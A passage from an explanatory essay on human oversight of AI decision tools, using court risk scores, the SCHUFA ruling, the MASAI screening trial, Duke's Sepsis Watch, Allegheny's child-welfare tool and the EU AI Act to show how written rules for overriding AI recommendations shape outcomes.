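In Virginia, the score may even have shielded judges from blame. Sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent after the state introduced a separate checklist for sex offenders, under which high scores permitted longer sentences. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they felt more comfortable being lenient when they could cite a low score as a second opinion. A judge may lose her career if someone she releases attacks again, but hardly anyone notices if she jails someone who would have been harmless. Stevenson and Doleac think this protection from blame best explains the shorter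 sentences, but they didn't test it directly.

The accidents Elish studied show that the nearest person sometimes gets undeserved blame, but they can't show how often, because they were prominent cases. People would want to avoid blame under any rule, so the missing rule is again only part of the cause. A record of what the radiologist saw, how long she had and what she was allowed to do would make it harder for the clinic to blame her unfairly and for her to use the tool as an excuse.

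### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. An organisation may not escape this restriction by having an employee make the final choice, given the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to keep up with payments and passes the result to others, such as banks. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with that person.

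If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a rejected applicant would be unable to get the score explained, because the bank could say it doesn't know how the agency calculated it and the agency could say it hadn't decided anything.

The test depends on what the recipient does with the score, so staff habits can change the score's legal status. For example, two banks might buy the same score from the same agency and tell staff to treat it as one factor among several. Staff at the first bank read each application and lend to a third of the people with poor scores. Staff at the second bank did the same for a year, then got busy, and now refuse nearly everyone with a poor score. The score may well have become an automated decision for the second bank's applicants but not for the first's, even though the software, contract and instructions are unchanged. The agency may not know that the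 second bank's practice has changed.

This can also happen when there is a rule. A bank that orders its staff to refuse everyone below a certain score draws strongly on the score by design. But that bank knows what it is doing and can take legal advice. Without a rule, the change is more likely to go unnoticed, because the second bank would have to examine its own decisions to find out whether it does the same.

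The ruling gives no percentage for "draws strongly". It concerned a credit score and a contract, so applying its reasoning to a hospital or a tax office would extend the ruling beyond the facts of the case. A score that counts as an automated decision can still be lawful. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the EU court sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permits this kind of scoring.

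### Telling good overrides from bad ones

The record on the clinic's list includes the first reading, the flag and the reason for the final decision, so it shows whether the tool changed a radiologist's mind. To learn whether the change was for the better, the clinic also has to record how the case turned out.

The clinic's radiologists accept 100 flags and order CT scans, which find 35 tumours. The manager is delighted with the tool. If the radiologists had noted their first readings, she might have learned that they had already spotted the problem in 60 of these cases, which included 25 of the tumours. In the other 40 cases, the radiologists changed their minds because of the flag, and the scans found ten tumours. The tool may still be worth the money, but it accounted for only ten of the 35 tumours found and led to 30 unnecessary scans.

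Recording people's reasons matters as much as recording their first readings. Virginia kept a database of every felony sentence, but judges could ignore a recommendation without explaining why. Stevenson and Doleac therefore had to guess at the reasons from the kinds of people whom judges treated leniently. They built a second risk score to test whether judges had departed from the recommendations because they saw risks that the first score missed, and found no sign of this. A box for reasons would have taken less work, although judges might have filled it with stock phrases.

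Outcomes are harder, because the decision itself can hide them. In an invented state, a tool recommends diversion for 1,000 defendants. Judges accept the recommendation for 440 of them, of whom 44, or 10 per cent, reoffend within three years. The judges override it for the other 560, who spend those years in prison. Nobody can observe what they would have done if they had been free, and any of these could be true:

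| Prisoners who would have reoffended | What the overrides achieved |
|---|---|
| 168 of 560 (30 per cent) | Judges picked out the riskier people |
| 56 of 560 (10 per cent) | Judges did no better than a lottery |
| 28 of 560 (5 per cent) | Judges locked up the safer people |

The state's records would be identical in all three cases. If the state retrained the tool on the 440 people whose behaviour it could observe, the new version would learn only about the sort of people judges were already willing to release.

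Stevenson and Doleac partly solved this problem in Virginia by looking at defendants just above and just below the line for a recommended prison sentence and estimating how many new charges imprisonment had prevented. Among these defendants, the risk of reoffending was about 13 percentage points higher in the highest-scoring third than in the lowest-scoring third. The score therefore contained some information even about people whom judges seldom released. The method can't show whether any particular override was right.

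The clinic's task is easier because it can follow up patients whose flags the radiologists dismissed, or offer scans to a random sample of them.

The lack of a rule directly causes part of this problem. Staff don't record their first readings or their reasons when nobody has told them to, and a rule could change that almost immediately. It wouldn't reveal what a prisoner would have done if released, or what happened after a flag was dismissed, unless the organisation also paid someone to find out.

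### Skill without the tool

Staff who rely on a tool may also get worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. They counted only procedures that doctors did without the tool, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

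The 19 doctors were all experienced. Before the tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The rate fell by six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Other explanations are harder to dismiss because the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. The review points out that the season, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could have produced the fall. For instance, if doctors kept the tool for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer adenomas to find in the other patients. The fall remained after a statistical adjustment, but the adjustment could allow only for differences that the centres had recorded. *Artificial Intelligence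 in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, also urges caution. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later prospective trial, describes the evidence on whether the tools improve or erode doctors' skill as still scarce.

The Polish study compares doctors' skill before and after four centres introduced an AI tool. It does not test the effect of rules for using the tool, so it cannot show that a missing rule caused the decline in skill. A rule that doctors examine the bowel themselves before switching on the tool might protect their skill by keeping them in practice. To test this, researchers would have to assign some centres to follow that rule and let others leave the tool on throughout, then measure how well both groups of doctors do without it.

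## What happens when the rules are written down

A Swedish hospital, an American hospital, a county child-protection office and the state of Kentucky have all written rules for using AI recommendations, and researchers have studied what staff did next. Other things usually changed at the same time as the rules, which limits how much of the result anyone can credit to them. A clean test would give two groups of staff the same AI tool, give only one group a rule for using it, and compare their decisions, but such tests are hard to find.

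### One reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women either to this standard reading or to a procedure based on an AI score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but looked at the images first without the tool's marks and then with them. They could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and if the tool failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram.

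The researchers wrote this rule, and the hospital's image archive enforced it by keeping separate worklists for single and double reading. A radiologist who worked through her list followed the rule without having to remember it.

The published totals suggest that compliance was nearly complete. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 36,815 had scores of 1 to 9, 2,875 scored 10 and 306 got no score. Full compliance would have meant one reading for each woman who scored 1 to 9 and two for everyone else, or 43,177 in total. The radiologists recorded 46,345, including readings at consensus meetings. That is about 3,170 more, almost the same as the surplus in the standard group, where radiologists did about 3,180 readings beyond two per woman.

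Another instruction relied on judgement. Readers had to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1 per cent, "except for obvious false positives". They recalled 189 of the 490 women the tool put in that category, and 136 of those had cancer. Nobody can tell whether the readers judged the other 301 to be obvious false positives or treated the instruction as advice, because the instruction didn't define "obvious".

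*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, over the whole trial, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, which was almost the same size. The AI group needed 44.2 per cent fewer readings, and its false-positive rate was not significantly higher.

The final results concern interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening and before the next one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to rule out an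 increase of more than 20 per cent, and it did.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 76 more of those and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 were probably cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier is a benefit. Others might never have harmed the woman, and chance may account for some. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

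The hospital introduced the tool and the rule together, so the trial can't show whether the same radiologists would have done worse with the tool but no rule. The extra cancers detected could be due to the tool's marks, the scores, the rule or all of them. The saving in work, however, was due to the rule, because somebody had to decide when a score would make a second reading unnecessary.

The trial also doesn't settle when readers should see the AI result. Its designers deliberately showed readers the score, expecting them to look harder at high-scoring scans and recall fewer women with low scores. Lehnen and colleagues note that ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish study of 55,581 women described earlier, hid the AI result from both radiologists, yet its approach also did better than conventional reading.

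A rule can also call in the second reader when the first reader and the AI disagree, instead of when the AI gives a high score, much like one of the rules simulated in Aberdeen. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a larger simulation, with more than 280,000 mammograms, in which such a rule cut second readings by up to 87 per cent and maintained screening performance.

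Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, told Lund University that getting started is in principle "merely to integrate an AI software into existing IT systems". A hospital that did only that would get the scores without the worklists, the experience requirement or the plan for scans that the tool can't score. It might also lack the trial's 16 radiologists, nearly all of them experienced, and the researchers who monitored the recall rate.

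### What the nurses at Duke had to add

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched Sepsis Watch in November 2018. The system uses AI to predict which emergency patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. An earlier warning system had overwhelmed staff with alarms without improving results, so clinicians and data scientists jointly designed the model and the workflow for using it.

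*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule for using the technology. A nurse from the rapid response team, which looks after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, monitors the emergency department on a tablet. She phones the emergency physician about every patient who meets the criteria for sepsis or is at high risk. The physician reviews the case independently and decides whether the patient needs treatment. If so, the nurse checks that the tests and antibiotics meet the three-hour and six-hour deadlines, and writes a note in the patient's record.

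The team also set the alert threshold so that one nurse would get at most four high-risk alerts an hour, and ran the system silently for three months before anyone acted on it. On an average day about 14 patients met the criteria and about seven more were at high risk.

Nurses used the system throughout the pilot, but Sendak and colleagues don't report how many of the required calls the nurses made, or how quickly. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven physicians. Nurses felt uncomfortable judging a high-risk patient on very little information, and often waited for more to appear in the record before they called. Waiting was sensible, but it used up some of the time an early warning is supposed to gain.

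The nurses also had to work out how to make the calls. One always mentioned something from the patient's chart, to show that she had read it and this was not "a cold call". Early on, some physicians asked whether the calls had to do with lawsuits, and worried about being sued if they decided not to treat and the patient then developed sepsis. One physician said every call was "completely disruptive to workflow". The rule left the final decision to physicians, and a nurse said she would find it hard to press a physician to start antibiotics when he didn't work with her and wouldn't know who she was.

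Elish and Watkins call this sort of work repair in *Repairing Innovation*. The new system had disrupted the usual relations between nurses and physicians, and the nurses did most of the repair, largely unnoticed. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk based on the same research, adds that the nurses drew on what they knew of the team's schedules. Even with written rules, the nurses at Duke still improvised. They knew whom to call about a red card on the screen, but worked out for themselves how to make the call succeed.

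Sendak and colleagues reported no results for patients. Before the launch, about half of the emergency patients with sepsis got all three recommended first steps within three hours, and the hospital planned to compare later figures with this. If the figure rose, the cause would be hard to identify, since the hospital had also trained the nurses, sent staff weekly compliance reports and spent nearly a dozen hours a week before the launch on getting nurses and physicians to talk to each other. The project took about 8,000 staff hours, not counting the time of students and trainees.

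Another hospital system let its nurses decide whether an alert was worth passing on. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that they passed on about 55 per cent of alerts, and that mortality fell after the alerts were introduced. The researchers think the alerts may also have made staff more aware of sepsis.

### A score that staff could overrule

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began scoring each report to its child-protection hotline from 1 to 20 for the staff who decide whether to send an investigator. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The county made investigation the default for the highest scores, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it. For most other reports, the score was advice.

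The Associated Press reported in 2022 that staff used their discretion to disagree with the scores about a third of the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a score when a glitch had made it wrong. If high scores had been binding, every score that the glitch pushed over the threshold would have led to an investigation of a family.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed staff and watched them work. Staff relied on what callers had told them, which the score did not take into account. They had learned little about how the tool worked, so they also relied on their own theories about its weaknesses. The tool predicted a removal within two years, but staff wanted to know whether the child was safe now. Some felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often. The county had given staff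 a formal right to override it, but an informal rule seems to have developed about how often to use that right.

An independent evaluation for the county by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince (2019) found that staff became somewhat better at picking out children who turned out to need further help, but found no clear sign that their decisions became more consistent. The county introduced the tool and the policies for using it at the same time, and the evaluation mostly compared decisions before and after that launch. Like MASAI, it therefore can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the policies.

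Overrides also affected racial disparities. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the county's actual decisions with a simulation in which the tool decided alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children sent for investigation was 20 percentage points in the simulation and 9 when staff made the decisions.

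### A law that judges outlasted

Kentucky came closer to changing the rules while keeping the same tool. Court officers there already calculated risk scores for people under arrest, but judges did not have to consider them until House Bill 463 required it in 2011. The law also made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. A judge could depart from the default only by giving a reason, though a few words were enough.

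In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail as soon as the law took effect. The share of defendants released rose only slightly, presumably because many who had previously faced money bail had been able to pay it. The change wore off over the next few years as judges returned to their earlier habits. While it lasted, more people missed court dates or were arrested again before trial.

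The law also reduced some drug penalties and encouraged police to issue citations instead of making arrests, so the people who came before the judges were somewhat different from those who came before them earlier. In 2013 the state replaced the scoring tool, which makes the later years harder to interpret. Neither change easily explains a sharp jump followed by a slow return.

Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* provides good evidence that the rule itself had an effect. She compared cases in which judges got a recommendation with similar cases in which they did not, and found that a recommendation to be lenient made them more lenient in borderline cases. She suggests that the recommendation gave them some protection from blame if the person they released went on to commit a violent crime.

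Her earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), looks at who benefited. Judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Part of the difference arose because judges in whiter counties changed their practice more, but there was also a gap within individual judges' decisions. Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional trends. Both findings can be true, because a defendant given money bail may pay it and go home.

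In Allegheny, people's overrides narrowed the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced, while in Kentucky overrides created a racial gap in how a formally uniform default was applied. When a rule allows overrides, someone needs to count them by judge and by group, because otherwise unequal treatment continues through exceptions to the rule.

The three American and Swedish rules that required something of decision-makers also differed in how hard they were to ignore. A MASAI radiologist would have had to work around her own worklist, and a hotline worker in Allegheny had to convince a supervisor. A judge in Kentucky just had to say a few words, and of the three places, only Kentucky returned to its old practice. This fits the idea that people keep following a rule when it is enforced, but elected judges differ from radiologists in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

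### Whether human oversight is a remedy at all

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks many written rules make matters worse. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

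Green's argument starts from research showing that people who use such tools often follow wrong recommendations, override right ones and fail to notice bias. Most of these policies therefore assume an ability that people don't have, but they still reassure the public. An agency that would otherwise have to defend a dubious tool can answer that an official checks every result, much as the Home Office did when it described IPIC to the regulator. If something goes wrong, the official can be blamed. Green would therefore make the agency justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve it.

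The best reply is that people can oversee a tool under the right conditions. Staff in Allegheny resisted wrong scores because they had information the tool lacked and the authority to act on it. The reviewers in Aberdeen found 11 extra cancers by checking a tool's flags. Much of the research behind Green's argument tested people who had neither extra information nor a procedure, so their failure is weak evidence about people who have both. Abolishing the duty to involve a person would also leave people who get a bad decision with nobody to explain their circumstances to.

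This reply justifies some oversight, but not the policies Green criticises, since few of them require the conditions that made it work. He could add that every agency will claim to meet those conditions. Testing the arrangement before relying on it, for instance with planted errors, would show whether the claim is true, and this is close to what he proposes. But nobody can test whether "meaningful oversight" works until somebody has written down specifically what the official is supposed to do.

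### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness is a weak defence against it.

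Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use and report if it finds a serious risk.

Neither article requires a general rule for disagreement. An official must be able to disregard a recommendation, but the Act leaves open whether she then needs a second opinion, what she should record and what happens to the case in the meantime.

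The Act contains one proper decision rule. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule has an actor, an action and a condition, and the Act's fines are the "or else".

Providers could create more such rules, because deployers have to follow their instructions. If the provider of a credit tool wrote that loan officers must record their own assessment before opening the score, a bank that ignored this would breach Article 26. But providers have little reason to make their products more work to use unless customers or regulators ask for such rules.

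These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. The second group would normally include a tool for reading X-rays.

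### A scheme for dividing decisions

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from the business research centre MIT CISR, offers companies a scheme for choosing how far to involve AI in a decision. The scheme sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how much damage a wrong answer does).

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, and have a person watch for patterns | Consequential: set limits in advance, and have people handle exceptions |
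| High ambiguity | Exploratory: let people experiment with AI | Strategic: people lead, and AI supplies analysis |

The main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company. Its managers decided that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and used this limit to work out which customer requests an AI agent may handle alone. Each agent has a named manager who is accountable for what it does.

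The scheme would make a company discuss these things before it switches a tool on, which many companies don't do. But it is still a proposal, based on about 30 interviews with executives at nine companies. The briefing describes its claim that companies which get this right will move faster and reduce risk as a prediction. The researchers did not compare companies that used the scheme with others, or question the staff who work under it.

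The scheme also measures risk by the financial, operational or reputational damage to the organisation. The tax office could call a penalty letter routine on that basis, since one wrong fine costs it almost nothing and it can refund the money. The taxpayer who was ill might disagree. For decisions that people and AI share, the scheme specifies who leads but not what a clerk should do about a recommendation she thinks is wrong.

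### Reopening a settled practice

Groups tend to reconsider their routines only on certain occasions, so a manager who wants to change how staff use a tool should know what those occasions are and when to expect them. An incident gets everyone's attention, but the discussion easily turns to the last person who handled the case. An audit is calmer and can show a pattern that no single case reveals, if someone kept the records.

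A model update can change the effect of a rule, just as moving a cut-off can, but it is easier to overlook. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the tool used in MASAI. The old version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the new version gave it to 93.5 per cent. The share of interval cancers given a 10 hardly changed. Under MASAI's rule, the update would send more of the detectable cancers to two readers, but another update could send fewer. Even without an update, scores may differ from what was expected. The tool's makers had calibrated it to give about a tenth of scans a 10, but only 7 per cent got one in the trial's first analysis.

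An advantage of legal deadlines is that everyone has to act at once. Kentucky's law took effect in every courtroom in the state on the same day and changed a practice far older than the scores. The Kentucky case also shows what can happen afterwards if nobody follows up.

One documented revision, at Duke, went better. Under the original rule, the rapid response nurse phoned a charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse which treatments were still missing. Sendak and colleagues found that the information needed to go straight to the people caring for the patient. A governance committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders approved the change, and the rapid response nurses began phoning the bedside directly. These nurses had also been using a standard paper form alongside the app. The next version of the app, in January 2019, took over some of the form's functions, with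 longer comments and a flag for treatments that a physician had ordered but nobody had yet given.

The nurses could report problems through a two-minute survey on the tablet, and the committee had the authority to act on them. But these changes came within months of the launch, while people still expected the system to change. The example doesn't show that a committee could as easily change a practice that had been in place for five years.

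### A provisional rule

An organisation that doesn't yet know what its rule should contain can still adopt a short one that expires. For the clinic with the X-ray tool, it might read:

> Until 1 March, the radiologist on duty enters "normal" or "suspicious" before the software shows the AI result. If she enters "suspicious", she orders a CT scan whatever the score. If she enters "normal" and the score is above 50, she looks again at the marked spot, makes her final decision and writes one line explaining it, whether or not she has changed her mind. If she cannot tell whether the spot is a scar, she holds the report for the second reader named on the rota. Each month, a colleague rereads 50 flags that radiologists accepted and 50 that they dismissed, without seeing the scores or the decisions. The head of radiology renews, changes or ends this rule on 1 March, or earlier if the supplier updates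 the tool or a missed tumour comes to light. If she has done nothing by 2 March, the software stops showing AI results.

The radiologist has to write the explanation whichever way they decide, so disagreeing with the tool takes no more typing than agreeing with it. Using the earlier invented figures for the radiologist and the tool, about 957 of every 10,000 X-rays would need a second look. At a minute each, that is about 16 hours of work, which the clinic should set aside before it announces the rule.

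The last sentence of the rule is there because review dates are easy to miss. If the rule continued without a review, a provisional arrangement would become permanent by default, like the improvised ones. Switching off the display makes a missed review noticeable the next morning. A clinic whose patients would be in danger without the tool would need a different consequence, such as a second reading for every dismissed flag until the review takes place.

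By March, the head of radiology would have several months of first readings, reasons and rereadings to review. If the colleague had found tumours among the dismissed flags, she could require a second reader for every dismissal. If the dismissals were sound and most came from bedside X-rays, she could exempt bedside X-rays and use the time for something else. If every one-line explanation was "scar", she would have to check whether those patients really had scars.
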